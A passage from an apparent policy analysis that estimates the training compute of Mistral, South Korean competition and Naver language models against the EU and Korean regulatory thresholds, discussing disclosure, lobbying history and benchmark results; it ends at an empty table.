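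The name "Medium" is also not evidence that the model falls below the threshold, because a dense model can have more active parameters than a much larger mixture-of-experts model. A dense model the size of Large 2 would cross the threshold with a third of the tokens that Large 3 needs. Medium 3.5's status remains unknown until Mistral or someone else provides a token count or details of the training run.

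### Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", on 6 October 2026, and the weights on 29 October. It is the company's only large model for which the number of chips and an approximate training time are both public.

The sources differ slightly on the inputs. Mistral gives 49 billion active parameters and 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives 4,000 GPUs and says training took "roughly two months". *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion active parameters. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the higher parameter figure includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. None of these differences changes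 an estimate by more than about 6%. The estimates don't use the total number of parameters, which Mistral's documentation gives as 1.05 trillion.

By the counting formula, Large 4 would reach 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion training tokens, or at 32 trillion with the higher parameter figure. Mistral hasn't said how many tokens it used.

The hardware method gives a higher result. Nvidia rates a Grace Blackwell GPU at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times the rate of an H200. At 40% utilisation, 3,800 of them would pass 10^25 operations in about 31 days, halfway through the run. The table shows the total after 60 days under different assumptions, and the number of training tokens this would imply if Mistral had used all of it for pre-training.

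| Assumed utilisation | Total after 60 days | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (SK Telecom's first configuration) | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 trillion |
| 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 34 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 67 trillion |

The bottom row is doubtful because the 67 trillion tokens in its last column would be an extraordinary amount of text. More likely, the chips averaged well below 40% utilisation, or Mistral spent part of the two months on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its attempts one token at a time and leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A utilisation of 30% is a better central assumption. It gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of about 7 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 if the estimate is off by a factor of two.

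The counting method leads to a similar conclusion if it includes reinforcement learning. If Mistral pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, using 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would be enough to cross the threshold.

Mistral reports that after the preview it continued reinforcement learning for three weeks, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a terminal, from 28% to 41%. The compute used for this training counts toward the legal total. If all 3,800 chips had been used for it at 10–20% of peak performance, those three weeks would have added 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The real figure may be lower because Mistral was also serving the preview to users from the same infrastructure.

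Large 4 therefore probably falls under the EU presumption. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would have had to average less than 20% utilisation for two months and then add very little compute in the last three weeks. SK Telecom's early trouble shows that this could happen on a new cluster, but it isn't the most likely outcome.

Even if every chip had run nonstop at its full 16-bit speed for the whole period, including the extra weeks, the total would have been under 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the Korean threshold.

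| Model | Main inputs disclosed | Main inputs assumed or inferred | Estimate and range (FLOP) | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Cost of training | Chip price, utilisation | 1.1 × 10^25 (5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25) | Unclear |
| Large 2 | 123 billion parameters | Compute from cluster details and benchmark scores | 2.1 × 10^25 (1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25) | Probably above |
| Large 3 | 41 billion active parameters, 3,000 H200s | 60 days, 40% utilisation | 6 × 10^24 (3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25) | Probably below |
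| Medium 3.5 | None that allow an estimate | | None | Unknown |
| Large 4 | 49 billion active parameters, 3,800 GPUs, about two months | 30% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^25 (7 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25) | Probably above |

### What Mistral has told the public and the Commission

If Large 4 did cross the threshold, Mistral probably had to notify the Commission before training began, because a company that reserves 3,800 of these chips for two months can predict the total compute. Neither Mistral nor the Commission seems to have announced a notification for any Mistral model, but a company can notify without publishing anything, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way.

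Mistral's clearest public statement of its own view is the Large 3 entry on its legal site, which classifies both the base and instruction-tuned versions as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. This agrees with the estimate but is weak evidence, because a model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose AI model, and Mistral may use one label for everything. The entry lists release dates and links to downloadable documentation, but gives no compute figure or range.

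Compute figures should nevertheless exist, because the Act requires technical documentation that includes the training time and the compute used, for example in FLOP. Providers give this documentation to the AI Office on request, so it need not be public. Large 3 is exempt from the requirement if it has no systemic risk, since Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence. Large 4 may not be exempt even without systemic risk. Franzen reported that Mistral planned a custom licence for it, and Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found the licence field in the documentation still marked "coming soon" three days after the preview. If the final terms restrict commercial use, Mistral must document the model even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October and directs users to Large 4, now its flagship.

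Mistral's training summary for Ministral 3 8B confirms that the company signed the EU's code of practice. Signing bound Mistral to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) only once one of its models qualified as having systemic risk. A signatory with such a model must write a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess risks and when a risk is too high to accept. It must also evaluate the model throughout its life and, in many cases, use methods at least as good as the state of the art. *AI Act Documents*, a commentary supporting the chapter, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered. All three are American, but the list is not exhaustive, and the commentary predates Mistral's Large 3 and Large 4.

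With Large 4, Mistral has done some of what the chapter asks for. Before Mistral released the weights, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation. Mistral also reports that the final model refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests in the company's tests. A careful company might do all this without any legal duty, so these steps don't establish how Mistral classifies the model. Open weights also limit such safeguards, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further until it stops refusing, and Mistral can't recall the copies.

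### Whether Mistral could rebut the presumption

Mistral may also have notified the Commission and argued that Large 4 should not count. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Mistral has good evidence that Large 4 doesn't match them. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's coding answers to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22% of the time. Maier's headline calls the model "mid-pack".

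Mistral's own claims about cybersecurity, one of the systemic risks the Act addresses, make it hard for the company to tell the Commission that Large 4's capabilities are unremarkable. In its October preview, Mistral called Large 4 "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and placed it among the top five in the world on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also pointed out that leading closed models score near zero on one of the tests because they refuse the task, while Large 4 will reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral could still reply that other models are ahead, since two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored higher on the same index by the time it released the weights.

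The first argument seems better, but accepting it would have an awkward result. A developer could use well over 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is very good at finding security flaws, publish its weights, and avoid the frontier duties because American companies had meanwhile trained a better model.

### The 2023 negotiations

Mistral had opposed rules of this kind from the start. In autumn 2023, the European Parliament was negotiating the final text of the AI Act with the member states and wanted binding duties for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no sanctions at first. They argued that binding rules should apply to uses of AI, not to the underlying technology.

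Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, similarly argued in public that the Act, as a product safety law, should regulate products. Supporters worried that fixed compliance costs would hurt young European companies most, because they had far less money than their American competitors. The three governments lost on the main point, since the December 2023 agreement included binding duties and the 10^25 threshold. President Macron complained soon afterwards that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

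Critics focused on who had made the case. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, had campaigned against strict rules for foundation models. The criticism grew when Mistral formed a multi-year partnership with Microsoft, which the *Timeline of Mistral AI* dates to 26 February 2024. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the story about European champions looked like a front for American-influenced lobbying.

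The partnership weakens the argument that Europe had to spare Mistral to be independent of American technology. It doesn't show that the argument was insincere in November, and the worry about costs didn't depend on who Mistral's partners were. Mistral also had a direct interest in the outcome. It launched Mistral Large on the day of the Microsoft announcement, eleven weeks after the political agreement. Epoch AI estimates that the model was already at the threshold.

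### Other European developers

No other developer in the EU appears to be close. Epoch AI searched recent releases, leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for large models, and Mistral's were the only EU models it placed above 10^25 FLOP. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The search dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover newer models.

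The German company Aleph Alpha released a model with 7 billion parameters in 2024. A dense model of that size would need almost 240 trillion training tokens to reach the upper threshold. Public projects in the EU have worked at a similar scale. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM-9B with EU support. It has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to qualify as a general-purpose AI model under the Commission's rough test, but only about 2% of the upper threshold.

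Black Forest Labs, also German, makes image generators, which need much less compute than large language models. Epoch AI used Stable Diffusion 3, reportedly trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, as its reference point, and as of mid-2025 it had not identified any image model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To cross that threshold, Black Forest Labs would have to use more than a hundred times as much compute as Stable Diffusion 3.

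Outside Mistral, the European model closest to the threshold is Apertus, from Switzerland, which is not in the EU. It is a public project of two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because both inputs are public, the 30% margin applies, and its upper limit of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP is still below the threshold.

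## South Korea's national model competition: LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif

The South Korean government subsidises several of the country's largest AI models through a competition that eliminates the weakest team in each round. Four companies submitted models in summer 2026. All four appear to be below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and only LG's comes close. Even if the highest estimate of its training compute is correct, LG's model would need about fourteen times as much to reach the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

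### How the competition works

The government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The government wants a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen consortia entered, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

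For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. Each team also received about $2 million to buy its own data. The government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

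Accounts of the budget and timetable differ. In December 2025, The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* put the investment at about 200 billion won ($136 million), with two finalists expected by the first half of 2027. Kan and colleagues give a total of about $350 million and say the original plan was to pick two winners at the end of 2026, then help them scale up during 2027.

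The chip pool was large enough for one team to cross the EU threshold if it used all the chips. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in 98 days, and a round lasts about six months. An equal split among three teams would give each only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP per round, which would also have to cover experiments and failed runs. Teams could have more compute in later rounds, because the government moves eliminated teams' resources to those that remain.

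Benchmark scores count for 40% of each evaluation, expert review for 35% and user testing for 25%. *Dopamo's 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that LG came first in the first evaluation and NC AI came last. The government also disqualified Naver for using components from a Chinese model. That left the competition one team short, so the government held an extra contest, which Motif Technologies won. Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, spun out of the AI infrastructure company Moreh in February 2025.

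The four teams published new models in July 2026, and on 18 August the government eliminated Motif. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and one more elimination will leave two winners.

Naver's disqualification also settled that teams may copy a foreign model's architecture but must train every component themselves, starting from newly initialised parameters. The compute estimates therefore don't need to include the training of another developer's model. But LG and Upstage reused parameters from their own earlier models, which complicates their totals.

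### LG AI Research

LG's models show that total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. EXAONE 4.0 is a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Its successor, K-EXAONE, is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active for each token. K-EXAONE therefore took about 28% less computation per training token, despite being seven times larger.

LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* describes three stages of pre-training for K-EXAONE but does not give the number of tokens. The estimates below assume 10 to 20 trillion tokens for each LG model. The lower figure is close to what the other three teams used in 2026, and the upper figure is the size of the pool from which Upstage selected its training data.

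On that assumption, training EXAONE 4.0 took between 1.9 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training K-EXAONE took between 1.4 and 2.8 × 10^24. Both are below the EU threshold, and this doesn't depend much on the assumption, because EXAONE 4.0 would have needed 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold and K-EXAONE 72 trillion.

It is harder to tell whether K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG released on 31 July 2026, falls under Korea's frontier AI rules. In its announcement, LG AI Research calls the model Korea's largest, at 750 billion parameters, but gives no token count or compute figure. The name of its download page, LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, indicates that 37 billion parameters are active.

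LG built this model by "upcycling" the first K-EXAONE and then continuing pre-training, according to LG's introduction to the model, which the AI vendor Interfaze reproduces on its page *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*. Upcycling means building a larger network from a smaller trained one, often by copying its experts, so that the new model starts with some of what the old one learned.

The first model's compute should therefore count toward the second's total. The EU counts the earlier training of merged models, and its reason for doing so also applies to upcycling, even though upcycling is a different process.

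If the second run also used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, it took 2.2 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the first model brings the total to between 3.6 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total may well be in the lower half of that range, since a model that starts from trained parameters usually needs less further training. To reach the EU threshold through pre-training alone, LG would have needed 33 to 39 trillion tokens in the second run, about three times as many as Motif used.

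K-EXAONE 2.0 is therefore probably below the EU threshold, though this isn't certain without a token count from LG. If the total is at the top of the range, about 9.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would be enough to cross the threshold. The model is below the Korean threshold under any assumption, because reaching it would take about 440 trillion tokens.

LG's method could matter more in later rounds. If a company builds each model from the previous one, its training compute accumulates, and the total could eventually cross the threshold without any single training run reaching 10^25 FLOP.

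### SK Telecom

SK Telecom discloses enough about A.X K2 to apply both the counting method and the hardware method. The model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, the same number as in A.X K1. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch, so A.X K1's compute doesn't count toward that total. A.X K2 kept the earlier model's tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and most of its data preparation system, but none of its parameters. Even if it had reused them, the two models' combined compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the EU threshold.

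Post-training adds little to the total. On the model's download page, SK Telecom reports fine-tuning on about 60.6 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the total, and reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. If the model had made 100 attempts at each prompt, each 20,000 tokens long, reinforcement learning would have added about 3%.

The draft Korean notice also counts data preprocessing. SK Telecom used a small AI model to score its documents for educational value and difficulty. Running a one-billion-parameter model over the whole candidate pool of 16.2 trillion tokens would have added another 2%.

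The hardware method gives an estimate of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.7 times the counting result. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the estimate assumes 40% utilisation.

Much of the gap arises because SK Telecom ran the forward pass twice to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so SK Telecom discarded most of them and recomputed them when needed. This raised the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so the chips performed about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, at a utilisation of about 31%.

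The EU total excludes such repeated calculations, so 1.6 × 10^24 is the better estimate. Even a perfect log of the chips' work would have overstated the total by a third. A company near the Korean threshold that relied on hardware logs would want to know whether it can subtract the repeated work.

SK Telecom first set its compute budget based on the number of chips and the schedule, then chose a model size to fit. It had about twice as much candidate training text as it could use. Training on all of it would have taken 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still well below the EU threshold.

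### Upstage

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Upstage trained it on 10 trillion tokens, then again on the best 1 trillion of those, and finally on 865 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. Counting the repeated tokens, training used about 11.9 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Its predecessor, Solar Open 1, has 102 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. If it was trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the same assumption as for LG, training took 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold would have taken about 139 trillion tokens.

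Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters from the old model into the new one, including those that represent individual tokens, and initialised the rest at random. That is 5.6% of Solar Open 1's parameters and 2.3% of Solar Open 2's. How much of the old model's compute this adds depends on how one reads the rule:

- If all the compute behind the old model contributed to the new one, the addition is up to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which more than doubles the total.
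- If only a share in proportion to the copied parameters counts, it is at most 8 × 10^22.
- If the measure is the training that Upstage saved, it is far smaller. In a test on a similar model with 200 billion parameters, the copied parameters cut the tokens needed to reach a given error level from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. That saving is worth about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total.

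The first reading best fits the Commission's wording, which counts merged models in full. But it gives a strange result, because Upstage would have to count more than a septillion operations for a head start that saved it less than a thousandth as many. The choice of reading makes no legal difference for Solar Open 2, but it would for a model just below the threshold.

The compute used for synthetic data is also uncertain. Upstage aimed for 60% of the text to be synthetic, or about 6 trillion tokens in the main stage. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data are private. If all of the data were private, models with 40 billion active parameters generated them, and Upstage discarded half of the output, generation would have taken about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice as much as training on the data. Adding all the compute for Solar Open 1 as well would bring the total to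 about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

The EU and Korean rules also seem to treat Upstage's post-training differently. Upstage trained twelve specialist versions of the model, for tasks such as mathematics, coding and office work, and then trained a single general model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The EU's exclusion for "parent" models would seem to cover all twelve specialists. If so, a developer could do most of its reinforcement learning in specialist models without that compute counting toward the EU total. Under the draft Korean notice, the specialists' compute would probably count, because their training materially contributed to the final model's performance.

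### Motif 3, where the methods disagree

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) gives 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active, and about 12.5 trillion training tokens:

6 × (13.2 × 10^9) × (12.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the Korean one.

An estimate of the compute has to use Motif's own token count, because its tokenizer turns common phrases such as "of the" into single tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers Motif tested, and using one of those counts would overestimate the compute by at least a fifth.

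An outsider who did not know the parameter and token counts could estimate the training compute from the hardware instead. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had access to 768 B200 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 168 days. If Motif had spent a whole six-month round on one training run, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and eleven times the estimate from parameters and tokens.

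The project's cost supports the same conclusion. Kan and colleagues put the total compute cost of Motif 3 at about $15 million at current prices, including experiments. If a B200 rents for $3 to $5 an hour, that buys 3 to 5 million chip-hours, or 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The agreement between these two figures is weak evidence that either is right, because they may not be independent. At those prices, $15 million would rent all 768 chips for about five to nine months, so the cost estimate may simply be the price of renting the whole cluster for the length of the project.

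Both figures measure how much computing Motif could have done, whereas the legal test is how much went into one model. At 40% utilisation, the 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training would have taken the cluster 17 days and cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million. At 20%, the time and cost would double. Either way, most of the $15 million must have gone on things other than this pre-training.

According to Motif's report, the company compared designs by training test models with about 10 billion parameters. It trained a preliminary version of Motif 3 solely to find its weaknesses and create better training examples. It also built seven specialist models and distilled them into the final model, much as Upstage did. Under the Commission's guidelines, Motif could leave the design experiments, and probably the specialists' training, out of its training compute count.

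The specialists' training compute wouldn't change the conclusion even if it counted. Motif trained six of them with reinforcement learning, in batches of at most 1,152 attempts of up to 192,000 tokens each. If all six had trained for a thousand steps at both maximums, they would have added 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14%.

The formula leaves out attention, which by a rough count from the published architecture adds about 6% at the passage length Motif used for most of pre-training, and more in the later stages, which used longer passages. Doubling the formula's result should cover all of this, and it would still put Motif 3 at a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Motif would have needed about 85 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to reach that threshold.

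The counting result is clearly the one to use. The hardware estimate for Mistral Large 4 is less prone to this error because it uses a reported training time, whereas the only period available for Motif was the length of the round.

### The estimates against both thresholds

In the table, the upper figure for A.X K2 is the hardware estimate. The upper figure for Solar Open 2 includes its predecessor and private synthetic data, and the one for Motif 3 is twice the counting result. The last two columns show how many times more compute each model would have needed to reach the thresholds.

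| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | To reach EU line | To reach Korean line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion (dense) | 10–20 trillion, assumed | 1.9–3.8 × 10^24 | 3–5 times | 26–52 times |
| K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 10–20 trillion, assumed | 1.4–2.8 × 10^24 | 4–7 times | 36–72 times |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 billion | 10–20 trillion, assumed, plus K-EXAONE's training | 3.6–7.2 × 10^24 | 1.4–2.8 times | 14–28 times |
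| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion, disclosed | 1.6 × 10^24, at most 2.8 × 10^24 | 4–6 times | 36–62 times |
| Solar Open 1 | 12 billion | 10–20 trillion, assumed | 0.7–1.4 × 10^24 | 7–14 times | 70–140 times |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 11.9 trillion, disclosed | 1.1 × 10^24, at most 3.5 × 10^24 | 3–9 times | 29–94 times |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion, disclosed | 9.9 × 10^23, at most 2.0 × 10^24 | 5–10 times | 50–100 times |

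Using total parameters in the formula would wrongly put Motif 3 at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and A.X K2 at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, both well above the EU threshold.

The government could have paid for a training run at the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP if it had backed a single team and found enough chips. At $4 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, such a run on B200s would cost about $120 million, roughly a third of the total budget that Kan and colleagues give. The government chose instead to support several teams over several rounds and to spend part of the money on data and researchers, which helps explain why the models are so far below the threshold.

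All seven models were trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so a company that offers one in the EU would probably have the four basic duties. LG and SK Telecom released their newest models under Apache 2.0 and could claim the open-source exemption from two of those duties. Motif's beta version restricted commercial use, which would rule out the exemption, but the company told Kim and Yoon that it planned to lift the restriction in the final release.

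### Motif 3 and compute as a proxy for capability

Training-compute thresholds depend on the assumption that more compute generally produces a more capable model. Motif 3 seems to count against this, because it had the least pre-training compute of the four models submitted in 2026 but the best benchmark results.

Kan and colleagues report that Motif 3 scored ten points above Solar Open 2, the next-best Korean model, on an index from Artificial Analysis. It also beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling. On that basis, they call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. Motif had raised $17 million, whereas Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had raised $2 billion in its first funding round.

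The companies' own test results show a less consistent lead:

| | Motif 3 | Solar Open 2 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | 9.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 37.0 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 72.3 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
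| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 78.2 | 80.0 | 75.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little because each company ran its own tests. For the Chinese model GLM-5.1, SK Telecom lists 62.3 on the long-document test and Motif lists 68.0, a gap almost as large as the one between A.X K2 and Motif 3. It is harder to attribute Motif 3's lead on Humanity's Last Exam to differences in testing, or its score of 35.3 on a banking customer service test, where Upstage reports 19.6 for Solar Open 2 and LG reports 14.2 for K-EXAONE 2.0.

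In the competition, Motif came first on benchmarks but last in both expert review and user testing, which together make up 60% of the score. One explanation is that Motif tuned its model to do well on benchmarks. Kan and colleagues accept that this might justify not ranking it first, but find last place baffling.

The judges' verdict is weak evidence about capability. Ten experts graded criteria such as "development strategy", "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour large companies and have little to do with how good the model is. Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors moving Motif's technology abroad. User testing is more relevant, but the users knew which company had made each model, and it isn't clear what they used the models for.

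Motif's training methods give a better reason for caution, because several of its specialist models were trained on tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks. One was trained to work in a computer terminal, and Motif 3 scored 74.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests that skill, almost level with the best model in Motif's comparison. Another got partial credit for declining to answer when it didn't know, and Motif 3 does well on a test that penalises wrong guesses.

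This means that the high scores may not carry over to less familiar work, though none of it is cheating, and Motif excluded coding tasks that overlapped with the SWE-bench test. On graduate-level science and scientific coding, Motif 3 scored lowest of the six models in the company's own comparison.

SK Telecom's two models make a cleaner comparison. A.X K2 has as many active parameters as A.X K1 and used fewer pre-training tokens, about 8.2 trillion against roughly 10 trillion. SK Telecom nevertheless reports that scores rose from 8.3 to 27.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 26.0 to 66.0 on the long-document test. The company credits better data, but it also did more post-training, so not all of the improvement comes from pre-training. Total compute did not increase much.

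Upstage isolated the effect of architecture by training two small models that differed in nothing else. The new design needed 210 billion training tokens to reach a given score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the old one needed 671 billion. On a second test, the old design needed only 1.8 times as many tokens as the new one.

Motif 3's total may also omit some of the compute behind it. About 70% of its pre-training text and most of its fine-tuning data came from datasets that Nvidia publishes. To the extent that AI models wrote or improved this material, someone else had already used compute to produce it. The EU rules let Motif leave that compute out because anyone can download the data. Motif 3 is thus partly evidence that a small company can benefit from a large company's spending, and its own 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP understates the compute needed to produce a model this good.

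Motif compared Motif 3 with five Chinese models on sixteen tests, and Motif 3 came first on two. Four of the five Chinese models have published sizes, with roughly two to four times as many active parameters as Motif 3. These results don't show that a small training run can now produce a frontier model. Models trained with ten or a hundred times more compute still seem to perform better. When the difference is about twofold or less, as among the Korean models, data and training methods can matter more.

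The capability a developer can reach without crossing a fixed threshold therefore rises every year. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, but South Korea's Article 32 includes no equivalent power.

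## Naver's HyperCLOVA X

Naver, the company behind South Korea's main search engine, has trained its own language models since 2021 under the name HyperCLOVA. None of the versions whose size and training data are at least partly public comes near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Naver's closed 2024 flagship is an uncertain case because the company disclosed neither its size nor its data. The models Naver is training now are also uncertain, because the cluster it is using could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

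### The first model and the closed flagship

Training compute is easiest to estimate for the 2021 model. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) describes a dense model with 82 billion parameters. Naver trained it on 150 billion tokens for most experiments and on 300 billion for the version it offered in a product. The counting formula gives 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the former and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the latter. The abstract mentions a corpus of 560 billion tokens, but Naver only sampled from it, so using that number in the formula would nearly double the estimate for the product version.

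The shorter run took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the cluster would have performed 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The run performed about 20% of that, so an outsider who assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated twice the actual compute.

HyperCLOVA X replaced this model with two, a large one called HCX-L and a small one called HCX-S. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) says the training data were a third Korean, a third multilingual and a third code, but its account of training gives no parameter, token or chip count. Naver also kept the weights closed and sold access through its own cloud. With an open-weight model such as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, outsiders can count the parameters themselves and then calculate how many tokens it would have needed to cross a threshold. They can't do this for HCX-L, because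 they have neither its parameter count nor its token count.

The speed of Naver's older hardware puts a rough ceiling on the compute used in its earlier training runs. Naver built a cluster of 4,000 B200 chips in January 2026 and said the cluster would cut a large training run from about 18 months on its existing infrastructure to about 1.5 months, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (2026). This implies that the older infrastructure was about a twelfth as fast, equivalent to some 2,400 A100s. At 40% utilisation, it would have needed almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and would have performed 4.7 × 10^24 in six months.

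This bound is more likely to be far too high than too low, because it assumes that one model used the whole cluster for half a year. The similar calculation for Motif 3 was also far too high. The bound could be too low by a factor of two if part of the promised speed-up came from 8-bit arithmetic, and it would not hold if Naver had rented other chips.

The amount of training data is a better reason to think HCX-L was below the EU threshold. If it had 82 billion parameters, like its predecessor, it would have needed 20 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, about three times as many as Naver used a year later.

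### The reasoning and open-weight models

In June 2025 Naver introduced its first reasoning model, HyperCLOVA X THINK, and this time it disclosed the number of training tokens but not the model's size. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) gives 6 trillion tokens for the first stage of pre-training and 1 trillion for the second, with no count for a third stage on longer texts. Its results table omits the model's size but lists those of its rivals, which have 14 to 32 billion parameters and which the report describes as comparable in size. Training a model in that range on 7 trillion tokens would have taken 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model trained on the same number of tokens would need 238 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times as many as the largest rival has.

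The next model has a confusingly similar name, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think. Naver released it with open weights as part of its work for the national competition. According to the HyperCLOVA X team's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the first of four pre-training stages used 6 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Naver gives no token counts for the other three stages. Even if they doubled the total, it would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to have made up the difference, since that would have taken roughly 30 to 35 trillion tokens. The model's attempts at software engineering tasks averaged 37,000 tokens, so Naver would have had to train on more than 800 million attempts.

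Two smaller open-weight models handle text, images and sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes the first, which has 8 billion parameters and can also produce all three. Naver followed it in June 2026 with SEED 4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The table uses an assumed range of 6 to 20 trillion training tokens for each model. The low end is the amount Naver used for the first stage of 32B Think, and the high end is the upper figure assumed for LG.

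| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | To reach EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
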